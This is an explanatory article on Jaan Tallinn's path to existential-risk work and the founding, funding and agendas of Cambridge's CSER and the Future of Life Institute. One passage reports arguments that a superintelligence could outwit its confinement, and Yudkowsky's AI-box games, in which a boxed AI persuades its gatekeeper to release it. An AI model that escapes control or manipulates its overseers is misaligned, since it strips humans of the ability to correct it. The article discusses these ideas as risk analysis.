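# Jaan Tallinn and the founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute

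## Why did a Skype engineer want new institutions for existential risk?

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet-calling service Skype. Since about 2009 he has put much of his time and money into reducing threats to human survival. He co-founded two organisations that work on these threats. With the philosopher Huw Price and the cosmologist Martin Rees, he started Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Two years later he and four others, including the physicist Max Tegmark, started the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States.

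Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, studied physics and ran a games company with schoolmates before working on Kazaa, which let users' computers exchange files directly, with no central store. The same technology went into Skype in 2003. Tallinn sold his shares when eBay bought Skype in 2005. Newspapers usually call him Skype's co-founder, but he calls himself one of its founding engineers.

### The basic ideas

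An existential risk is a threat that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave this definition as CSER's executive director in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, with an asteroid strike as the example. CSER's founders mostly used the term more narrowly. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) roughly limited it to catastrophes that are "our fault", meaning that they arise from human technology. He argued that scientists already understand asteroids and volcanoes comparatively well, and that human inventions are the larger source of uncertainty.

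Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of areas. The AI of the 2000s was narrow. A program that could beat a chess champion could do nothing else. An intelligence explosion might quickly take machines from narrow AI to superintelligence. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed this idea in 1965. A machine clever enough to design machines could design a better version of itself, which could then do the same.

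If a system improves at a speed proportional to the ability it already has, its ability grows exponentially, much as an infection spreads faster the more people carry it. Tallinn drew that comparison in April 2026 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He pointed to two feedback loops already running. AI coding agents help to build the software for training the next generation of AI, and chip designers use AI to design the chips it will run on. Both loops still depend on companies and factories. A full intelligence explosion would need a system in a data centre to improve itself without waiting for new hardware.

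Good was hopeful about such a machine. He thought human survival depended on building it, according to the University of Cambridge's November 2012 announcement of the plan for CSER. Tallinn came to fear that building it could instead threaten human survival.

### From Skype to Yudkowsky

In 2007 Tallinn came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay by the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted that superintelligence would end human civilisation within thirty years. Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand other articles and blog posts. According to Popular Science's 2018 profile *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, put them in order and format them for his phone, then spent most of a year reading them. He recalled on Manifold that he was still working at Skype and looking for something to do next. His software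 also marked which of Yudkowsky's cryptic links were worth following and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky had stopped replying.

Tallinn then sent Yudkowsky an email calling preparation for AI that surpasses human intelligence "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met in 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky remembered being struck that Tallinn understood the details. Afterwards Tallinn wrote a cheque for $5,000 to the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2018, Popular Science reported, he had given more than $600,000 to MIRI and more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

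Tallinn's concern about AI appears to predate his early investment in the AI company DeepMind, although Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traced the concern to that investment. Tallinn met Yudkowsky in 2009 and believes he has known DeepMind's Demis Hassabis only since about 2011.

Tallinn describes his way of judging arguments as debugging. In the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, a public interview by Nathan Labenz at an effective altruism conference, he said that he looks for the bug in an argument and, if he cannot find one, gives its conclusion some probability. The argument that AI could improve itself persuaded him, and nine years after meeting Yudkowsky he still thought this a realistic possibility. By then he had added a slower scenario, in which machines reach or pass human level but their workings remain too opaque for them to redesign themselves. There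 would be no intelligence explosion in that case, but humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet, and he expected that alone to be destabilising.

### The case for a distinct danger

Tallinn argues by comparison when he talks to people who are not programmers, although he distrusts comparisons. CSER's *Jaan Tallinn on thinking from first principles* quotes an interview in which he said that metaphors are quick and easy but imprecise, and that nobody can predict an unprecedented event by matching it to a familiar one. So it helps to examine each comparison in his argument separately and see how far it holds.

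The case begins with the claim that machines can match and then pass the human brain. Price and Tallinn argued in 2012 that biology has already produced thinking matter in a container the size of a skull, and that it would be irresponsible to assume computers will never match it. Price added that evolution built the brain under severe limits. It had to fit through a birth canal, for instance, and run on roughly 1,000 calories a day. He granted that biology might have hit some maximum, or that people might never work out how brains think, but he would not bet his grandchildren on either. These arguments don't establish when machines would match the brain.

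Loveless (2012), in *The Intelligence Stairway*, reported on a lecture Tallinn gave in Cambridge in February 2012. Tallinn described a series of agents that have controlled the Earth's future, each of which created the one that displaced it. In his model, evolution produced humans, human technology is now taking over from evolution as the main force shaping the future, and machines able to direct their own development would come next. The model has so few steps that it illustrates this prediction more than it supports it.

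Tallinn uses a comparison to explain why a more capable machine would be dangerous even without malice: superintelligence is to humans what humans are to gorillas. Price explained in the University of Cambridge announcement that gorillas are dying out because people control the environment in ways that suit people, and that hostility has little to do with it. In 2018 Tallinn made the point more literally. If the planet's temperature changed by a hundred degrees, a small change on an astronomical scale, humans would die within minutes, but a machine would have no need of its own to keep the temperature where it is.

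Unlike gorillas, who did not design humans, people can choose what goals to give an AI, but Tallinn says that choosing well is hard. In the 2012 lecture he suggested that a machine with general intelligence would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug. The researchers he funds also worry about goals that sound harmless. In Bostrom's story, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible uses the atoms in human bodies to make them.

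Tallinn argues that switching such a machine off or locking it up might not work, because a sufficiently intelligent system might understand its constraints better than the people who designed them. He asks his listeners to imagine waking in a prison built by blind five-year-olds. The closest thing to a test of this claim is weak evidence. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, by text chat, to release him. He says he succeeded three times out of five.

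The seat belt comparison is instead an argument for acting under uncertainty. As Price relayed it, wearing a belt makes sense even if an accident is unlikely, and even though belts occasionally make things worse. Tallinn had made the same point more bluntly in his 2012 lecture, arguing that dangerous AI deserves attention because its probability is unknown but above zero. On its own, that reasoning would apply to nearly any catastrophe one can imagine. Seat belts are also cheap, and crash statistics show that they work. The comparison is therefore good support for paying some researchers to study the problem, but much weaker support for anything costly.

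In a BBC interview reported in Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), Tallinn called for a moratorium on further training of AI models, arguing that they could begin to improve themselves without human help. His demand rests on an estimate of the danger far higher than "above zero". In April 2026 he told Manifold that if he gave up working on the problem and went dancing, humanity would be "like 80, 80% doomed or something". Price never put the danger that high, and while setting up a centre with Tallinn he wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for Tallinn's gloomier estimates.

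Tallinn calls himself a convinced consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, and he chose existential risk by looking for the area where his own effort would make the most difference. In remarks reproduced in *Jaan Tallinn on existential risks* (Krakovna, 2015), he said that inequality and global warming are clearly important, but that he could not make a significant difference to them.

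### The objection from present harms

Some people who work on AI safety think the focus on existential risk is misplaced. Terah Lyons, then executive director of the Partnership on AI, a membership body concerned with AI safety and related issues, made this complaint to Popular Science in 2018. Critics said AI systems were already doing harm because white men designed most of the algorithms or because the data behind them was biased. Lyons warned of "building a world that we don't want to live in" if the field neglected such problems. She had ties to Tallinn's circle, since several of the institutes he funds belonged to the Partnership.

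Tallinn replied that superintelligent AI brings threats of its own. Over dinner at a Cambridge conference, he told another guest that he was not interested in near-term risks. He explained why in the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, where he said he expected a "fairly stark phase change" between systems that outdo people in certain domains and superhuman systems that can develop technology themselves. He doubted that work on the first would automatically carry over to the second.

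Lyons thought that some of it would. Weeding out bias, she said, is a precursor to problems that people might face with superintelligent AI. So the two were closer than the exchange suggests, and they disagree largely on the technical question of how well the work transfers. Tallinn has even funded some of it, giving cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 at the time to Faculty AI in 2018 and 2020 for research on bias, transparency and privacy. He had also invested in the London company. He told Kahn that methods for explaining an AI's decisions are useful in medicine today and might also make it safer to deploy something smarter than people.

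Neither of them offered evidence on whether talk of extinction takes attention or money away from present harms. Some people in AI safety favour campaigning on harms that the public finds easier to grasp, hoping that this will also reduce the risk of extinction. Tallinn has rejected that compromise, telling Manifold that people should say what they are actually worried about, without dismissing the other problems.

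### What was missing in 2011

Tallinn wanted new organisations partly because he did not expect companies to do the work on existential risk. In a 2015 interview excerpted in Afflictor's *As We Get More And More Powerful Technology*, he argued that markets usually steer technology well because customers reward products that serve human values. He thought this feedback could fail once a technology became powerful enough, or if armies developed it outside the market, and then somebody would have to think ahead. He also preferred nonprofits, reasoning as a programmer that a system with two targets, profit and the good of the world, will have to trade one against the other.

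Tallinn's model for thinking ahead was LA-602, a Manhattan Project report in which physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction and burn up the atmosphere. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Tallinn (2015) called it probably the first piece of existential risk research. He wanted more reports like it, including some on AI and synthetic biology.

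Few people were in a position to write them. Tallinn recalled in 2026 that when he started, there were "just like a few niche groups". One was the Singularity Institute, an independent nonprofit whose best-known thinker was self-taught. FHI already had a university's backing, so the subject had at least one academic home. Older bodies such as the Pugwash Conferences, in which Rees had taken part in the 1980s, brought scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons.

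At an anniversary panel, which CSER (2021) summarised, Tallinn said that the field had been short of funding, talent and reputation in 2011. He thought academics needed all three before they would risk working on the subject. He could supply funding himself, at least at first, and he usually gave a new group a little seed money, then more if it proved productive. Reputation was harder to provide. Young researchers had good career reasons to avoid a topic their colleagues found embarrassing, so the field's poor reputation also kept talent away. Tallinn himself has spoken of evaluating arguments by "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute", and he admitted in 2015 that claims about existential risk tend to "attract cranks", though he insisted that there was a serious scientific argument behind them.

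In the University of Cambridge announcement, Price said that if the risks were real, it was an additional danger that scholars ignored them because they sounded like science fiction. Cambridge, he said, could lend them "academic respectability". By 2021 Tallinn judged that the field's reputation had greatly improved, in part because a centre now had both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title. But he was a founder speaking at an internal celebration, and the considerable advances in AI over those ten years may also have helped. In 2018 he had been more guarded, saying that unemployment was still the weirdest effect of AI one could raise in respectable company.

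Tallinn had meanwhile found that he could use his own reputation from Skype, which he called a brand, to draw attention to arguments that he believed but that people ignored when they came from unknown authors. This had worked on Price. When the two shared a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, Price already knew of the intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone so practical who was so worried about it.

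## How was the Cambridge centre founded, and how large a part does AI play in it?

The taxi was taking both men to a conference dinner. They were in Copenhagen for the 2011 meeting of FQXi, an institute that funds research on foundational questions in physics, and Tallinn had come to talk about AI. A member of the audience described his 30 August talk the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). According to the post, Tallinn had no doubt that people would build a superior AI in the near future. The blogger found him likeable but admitted to knowing too little about the subject to say anything intelligent to him.

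*Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reported Price's joke that, finding himself in a taxi with a founder of Skype, he thought he had better talk to him. Price asked what he did these days, and Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the risk from AI. Price gave two slightly different accounts of how Tallinn rated his own risk. In the University of Cambridge announcement of November 2012, he recalled Tallinn saying that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Two months later, Price wrote that Tallinn had thought the chances about equal, and added that Tallinn was not always so gloomy.

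Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, who had been warning about technological catastrophe since his book *Our Final Century* (2003) and worried mostly about biotechnology. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Tallinn, Rees and their circles. He met Tallinn privately soon after Copenhagen, then arranged with Rees for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, probably the one Tallinn gave in February 2012, so that all three could meet. When they did, they agreed to set up a centre.

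### A centre on paper

CSER's website went up in June 2012, and Price dates the centre's existence, "at least online", from then. The founders first called it the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, the name used in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), a notice of 29 June. In November the university announced that the three had come together "to propose a new centre". The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study written for a national assessment of research, later treated that month as the founding date.

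In November 2012 CSER had no premises, no research staff and no long-term funding. In 2013 Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities agreed to host it and provide logistical support. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI in Oxford, became part-time acting manager. CSER could now hold lectures and workshops, but it still had no research team. As late as April 2015, Hebden wrote that the centre "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place", and called it a meeting of minds. According to CSER's *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015.

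In 2012, three people agreed to set up CSER and announced it. Its own staff began research about three years later, four years after the taxi ride.

### What each founder brought

Price brought the other two together, and as a Cambridge professor he could apply for grants in the university's name. Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, brought scientific standing and had long pressed Cambridge to engage with big policy questions. The field had a poor reputation, and Price told Hebden that the founders had deliberately filled their advisory board with very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Early members included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers.

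Price thought the plan was working. He said that by 2015 AI risk had become much more mainstream than two years earlier, "partly thanks to CSER". The founders of DeepMind and other well-known figures in the industry had also begun to voice concern in the preceding months.

Tallinn provided the first money. Popular Science put his initial contribution at close to $200,000, and the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* also credits his donation with setting up the centre. The money paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach and staff time for writing grant applications. It also bought out part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI, so that he could run CSER under the guidance of the three founders. Most of this seed funding went on attracting attention and further money, and other donors would have to pay for a research programme.

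Tallinn's reputation and contacts also helped. From the start, Price had wanted to connect Tallinn's circle with Rees's. When Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. Tallinn also made the case in public, through his lecture and an article he wrote with Price in the summer of 2012.

### Who paid after Tallinn

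After the November announcement, Price approached FHI about applying for funding together. In January 2013 they asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Nick Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it. The bid passed the first two rounds, and CSER later reported that the assessors had ranked it highly but rejected it in the final round. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded, so its failure probably explains much of the wait until 2015.

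He told Hebden that people wrongly imagine "the University just gives you money" if famous people set up a centre. Two private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, kept CSER running through the following year. Wage worked in finance and belonged to the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours, and Elenowitz ran an angel investment fund in New York. CSER spent their gifts on much the same things as Tallinn's. The Templeton World Charity Foundation then supported a research project under Price, which began in October 2015, a month after the first postdocs arrived, and ran until September 2018.

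CSER's *Fundraising Success* announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust for 2019 to 2024, with matching funds from other donors. CSER described this as its move from a "start-up" to an established part of the university. It thanked nine other donors by name, including the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the environmental Grantham Foundation. Tallinn was not on the list, but two of the nine had close ties to him: FLI, which he co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a programme through which he makes much of his later giving.

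FLI also made a $1,000,000 grant that paid for a five-year director's post. CSER could not have recruited a director without the grant, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*. CSER (2023) announced the appointment of Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, as director from July 2023. He left the post less than two years later.

The most lasting gift came through Rees, whose friend Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur, gave several million dollars to endow a professorship within CSER. Income from the invested endowment pays for the post, so it does not depend on the next grant. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees called the gift a step towards making CSER permanent. According to the University's *Spotlight on cultivation*, Feinberg asked for Rees's name in the title. The post is now the Rees Feinberg Professorship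 of Global Risk. Feinberg's worries include AI, but he also spoke of floods, solar flares, pandemics and nuclear confrontation.

### A centre for AI, or for everything?

Price wrote that AI was the case that "got me into this business", but he joined on a more modest claim than Tallinn's. He set aside whether machines could really think. As in his comparison with gorillas, he was concerned with whether they could control the environment better than people do. He argued that nobody would expect an automated furniture factory to do philosophy, but that this would not make it any less dangerous.

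He then challenged sceptics to say what level AI could reach, such as that of a fish or an early mammal, and to name the next step in evolution that no machine could match. This puts the burden of proof on the sceptics without giving a date or probability. Price concluded only that he saw no compelling reason to be confident that humans would come through such a change in reasonable shape.

He and Tallinn wrote only about AI in *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012). They compared it to a suspicious package and quoted the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who, when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, replied, "Yes, but only briefly". But the founders had already given the centre a wider scope, naming biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change alongside AI in their June 2012 statement. Hebden attributes this breadth to Rees's influence. The university's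 announcement that November listed AI last among the dangers, as "even artificial intelligence", but was mostly about it.

The wider scope had a practical advantage because the scholars CSER hoped to attract disagreed about what to fear. A centre for AI alone would have had little to offer one Cambridge zoologist, for example, who told Price that he worried most about designer bacteria and found AI risk comparatively far-fetched.

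Tallinn valued the breadth for much the same reason. By 2018 CSER had some twenty researchers, who studied climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as well as AI. He told Popular Science that the subjects other than AI were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people who came because of a threat they already accepted would stay because of superintelligence.

By contrast, CSER's stated aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation from any cause. AI is one of its four research areas, alongside biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risk in general, and CSER does not rank them. At the anniversary panel in 2021, Tallinn himself described the founders' aims in broader terms that do not depend on AI. According to CSER's summary of his remarks, the three founders had different visions: a centre with strong links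 to the British government, one that would increase the topic's impact in the world, and one that would do "hardcore" academic research.

The "gateway drugs" remark is therefore good evidence of why Tallinn tolerated a broad agenda, but we can't infer much from it about what CSER does. Some of the centre's work on other risks has been much too substantial to count as just an introduction to AI risk. In May 2014 Dasgupta co-organised a workshop on sustainability at the Vatican, and its report partly informed the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment. CSER researchers also helped to create a parliamentary group on future generations, after a paper they had supervised recommended one.

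Not everyone who came for another subject moved on to AI. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist, first heard the term "existential risk" at a lunchtime discussion series in Cambridge. In her first week at CSER, she worried that outsiders would dismiss it as "flakey doom-mongering" or a vanity project. She stayed, and at the 2021 panel she was still talking about biology. She is only one person, and nobody seems to have counted how many people took the route Tallinn had in mind.

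CSER's present director, S. M. Amadae, argues for studying the risks together because a single measure might protect against several disasters. Amadae told Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter could all cause food shortages. This argument works well for catastrophes that leave survivors in need of food. It is less helpful for the danger that most worries Tallinn, because a grain reserve would not protect people from a superintelligence that had taken control.

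### The AI work

CSER's largest contribution to AI research may be a neighbouring centre that it helped to start, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER launched it in 2016, with £10 million over ten years, after helping to organise a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Price became its academic director, according to The Long and Short's *We need the best of human intelligence*. The new centre took on a much wider range of questions about AI than Tallinn did, including discrimination, transparency and automated warfare. Some of these are the near-term risks he said he had no interest in.

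CSER's best-known AI publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is about how criminals, states or propagandists might use AI for cyberattacks, physical attacks and the manipulation of information, rather than about runaway machines. It grew out of a workshop that CSER and FHI jointly organised. Because data was lacking, the researchers consulted experts in a structured way meant to control for bias. They suggested that AI developers might need to assess the risks of their results before publishing them.

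In its case study, the university claims that this report had a large influence. In early 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results, "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", which set off a wide debate about publication. Members of CSER then worked on more detailed publication norms with the Partnership on AI. The evidence for CSER's part is a testimonial from a programme lead at the Partnership. It has some value as evidence, but it comes from a collaborator, and the university was writing for assessors who reward influence.

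Another claim in the same document is less well supported. The university credits CSER with "significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper on AI, but its evidence is a copy of the advice CSER submitted, which does not show that the Commission followed it.

Since about 2019 CSER has done much of its AI work through AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme with the Leverhulme centre. Its researchers study how AI might affect society in lasting or extreme ways, look for measures that would help across many possible futures, and work with governments and companies to put them into practice. This work is closer to Tallinn's concerns. Ó hÉigeartaigh took charge of the programme when he stepped back from running CSER. He returned as interim director and then, according to *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*, handed over to Connelly in 2023 to concentrate on AI governance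 and safety.

CSER researchers have also contributed to policy proposals. The University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts* summarises a report arguing that chips and data centres may be the most effective targets for rules to reduce AI risk. In other work, researchers proposed rewarding people who find biased algorithms and creating a global team of hackers to test AI systems.

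AI has become a bigger subject at Cambridge as a result, but CSER has not become an AI centre. In 2023 the university brought CSER, the Leverhulme centre and a third centre, for "human-inspired AI", together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute's *Our Research* describes CSER as studying extreme risks in general and the Leverhulme centre as studying AI in particular. By January 2025 CSER's team page listed Ó hÉigeartaigh among its alumni and gave his title as head of the joint AI programme.

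### CSER today

Amadae became director in March 2025. She is a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works mainly on nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Part of her work on AI concerns nuclear weapons. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* mentions a study of machine learning in nuclear systems that she wrote with CSER's Shahar Avin, and a book in progress on "computational tyranny", about how digital media increasingly envelop human communication. She helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons in May 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*.

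In Feder's account of CSER in August 2026, AI is one concern among several. One researcher has developed a bond index that would help large investors avoid fossil fuels or AI. Others have worked inside government agencies on arms control and online regulation, or joined military leaders in role-playing exercises about how easily a decision can raise the risk of conflict. CSER has also started a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. Its first class of about 30 students from 14 countries graduated in July 2026, and a PhD programme is due to open in autumn 2027. When asked for his worst nightmare, Rees named an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of the world's electricity and internet networks.

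It is less certain whether Tallinn still has a formal role. In January 2025 CSER listed him as one of fifteen members of its advisory board, along with Rees but not Price, and CSER's *Jaan Tallinn* still listed him as a member that February. The Future of Life Institute's current biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, calls him a co-founder of CSER and mentions several of his other positions, but not a seat on CSER's board. The biography is short, so the omission may mean nothing. In any case, an advisory board does not govern, and by 2021 CSER had a separate management committee chaired by Dasgupta.

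## How was the Future of Life Institute founded, and how did it come to concentrate on AI?

FLI also goes back to the 2011 physics meeting in Copenhagen. Tallinn worked on it with two cosmologists, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz. In March 2013 Tallinn, Tegmark and Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer reasoning. In its case studies of former participants, CFAR (2017) recorded that the three of them and Aguirre already wanted to do more about existential risk.

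The founders still needed people to do the work. In the autumn of 2013, Tallinn and Tegmark visited Citadel, a group house in Boston. Its residents belonged to the "rationality" community, which had formed around Yudkowsky's writing. One of them was Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student who had not thought much about AI safety before 2011. She became the fifth founder and coordinated the volunteers, many of whom worked from the house.

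CFAR wrote this account to demonstrate its own influence, but Tegmark supported it. He told CFAR that meeting so many talented idealists had made him confident that the project could succeed. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community, FLI would probably not have taken the form it did, although some of the founders would most likely have started another project on existential risk.

Tegmark became president and recruited well-known advisers, including Stephen Hawking and George Church, who already advised CSER, and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman, whom he knew. Tallinn brought money and his ties to CSER and MIRI. FLI regarded CSER, MIRI and FHI as sister organisations, but meant to do less research and more outreach than CSER and FHI.

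### The launch and the first money

FLI held its launch event, a panel discussion chaired by Alda, at MIT on 24 May 2014. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes the original mission, which included "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future" and did not mention AI.

The panel covered a similarly broad range of topics. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of Technology* (2014), Church spoke about synthetic biology, the geneticist Ting Wu about personal genetics, and the economist Andrew McAfee about the gains and inequality that new machines might bring. The physicist Frank Wilczek discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn discussed AI in the long term.

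Tallinn and Matt Wage, who also helped keep CSER running, provided FLI's seed funding. FLI has not published the amount of either gift. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a compilation of US tax filings, puts total contributions in 2014 at $201,329. Its summaries don't name donors, but Tallinn could not have given FLI itself more than that amount that year.

Tallinn's next gift is better documented. In its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thanked him for having "single handedly funded" its first big conference, in Puerto Rico. FLI spent about 5 per cent of its $2.9 million on conferences in 2015, mainly on this one, which suggests it cost up to about $145,000. FLI later budgeted at least $150,000 for a follow-up.

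Tallinn spoke at the launch, at the Puerto Rico conference and at a dinner for journalists in San Francisco in June 2015. FLI does not list him among the conference's organisers. His recorded contributions in these years were mostly money and speeches, and Krakovna, Tegmark and the volunteers appear to have done most of the daily work.

He also joined the board of directors and still serves on it. The filings list him as an unpaid director every year from 2014 to 2024 except 2020, when they name only the president, treasurer and secretary. The gap probably reflects how FLI filled in the form, because FLI's *Finances* page states that he has served since the founding. FLI's *Our people* page lists the five founders as the entire current board, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

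Unlike CSER's advisers, the directors of a US nonprofit govern the organisation. Together they approve its budget and main policies, and appoint and supervise its chief executive. The law requires them to take reasonable care over decisions and to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. A director normally has one vote and cannot individually give orders to staff. FLI says its board and staff decide its policy positions and that donors do not influence them, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", who is both a donor and a director.

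### The Puerto Rico conference

By mid-2014 FLI had a plan to bring AI researchers together, develop safety guidelines and make AI safety more mainstream. It brought the researchers together in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015, with some organisational help from CSER. Most members of the scientific committee built AI or taught others to build it. They included the three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell, who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Tegmark was also on the committee.

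FLI admitted no journalists to its Puerto Rico conference, and participants agreed not to share one another's remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, law and ethics, when machines might reach human level, and what might happen after that. Participants had more than two hours each afternoon for informal discussion on the beach. Tallinn spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", alongside Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg were on the panel that followed.

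The 79 participants agreed on an open letter asking for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and on a longer document about which research to do first. They could do this without agreeing on whether an intelligence explosion would happen. In FLI's review of 2015, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the time it ended. More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year, and FLI later counted 11,251.

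The letter began with the huge potential benefits of AI and did not ask anyone to stop building it. A researcher who worried only about unreliable software could sign it as readily as Tallinn could, so the signatures are poor evidence that the field had come to share his fears. They are better evidence that work on AI safety had gained the respectability he found missing in 2011.

Open Philanthropy, an outside funder that attended the conference, also thought it had worked. It wrote in *Future of Life Institute general support* that the conference had attracted prominent people who had not previously shown interest in AI safety, and seemed to have led many of them to take the subject more seriously.

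### Musk's $10 million

At the end of the conference, Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He gave the letter as his reason. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and reports that he agreed with them.

FLI then invited proposals, and about 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million. With 16 reviewers, FLI chose 37 teams and awarded them about $7 million on 1 July 2015. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals.

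The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI strategy. Russell received $342,727 to study how machines might learn human values, and MIRI received $250,000 for work on superintelligence. Other teams worked on more ordinary problems, such as predicting when a neural network will make mistakes. Some studied the regulation of autonomous weapons and the effect of AI on jobs. Researchers could therefore take the money without accepting Tallinn's view of the danger, as they could when signing the letter.

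AI already had a leading place in FLI's programme before Musk's gift. The founders had planned the conference months earlier, and Tallinn, who had worried about AI since 2009, paid for it before Musk announced the gift. Musk's money, about fifty times FLI's whole income in 2014, made AI by far the largest part of the programme. AI research grants made up 89 per cent of FLI's spending in 2015.

FLI kept working on other risks. It held a meeting on biotechnology in April 2015 and later planned to spend about $100,000 on a campaign to discourage universities and cities from investing in the makers of new nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support in 2016 but doubted that the nuclear campaign would change much. It reasoned that FLI had brought attention and credibility to AI risk, which other subjects did not necessarily lack. This may help explain why FLI concentrated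 on AI. Governments had taken nuclear war seriously for decades, so famous signatures could add less there.

### From grants to campaigns

FLI campaigned almost from the start. In July 2015 it published a second open letter, written with Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which called for governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons. The January letter had not called for a ban on anything.

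In January 2017 FLI gathered more than 100 people at Asilomar in California for a second AI conference. CSER (2017) reported that Tallinn, Price and Rees all gave talks or sat on panels. The participants drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which cover research and the conduct of AI developers. Under one principle, superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation. According to Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the principles. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but they were not binding.

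Later in 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons that has had more than 100 million views, according to FLI's *Our history*. It also mobilised 3,700 scientists in support of the United Nations treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. FLI did this with little money. It paid no salaries until 2021, and its income in 2020 was under half a million dollars.

Then Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth far more than all its earlier income. FLI describes the gift as unconditional and says that Buterin has no part in its decisions. The first seven rows below come from tax filings that ProPublica compiled, and the last comes from FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025.

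| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.2 million | $0.02 million |
| 2015 | $2.1 million | $1.7 million |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million |

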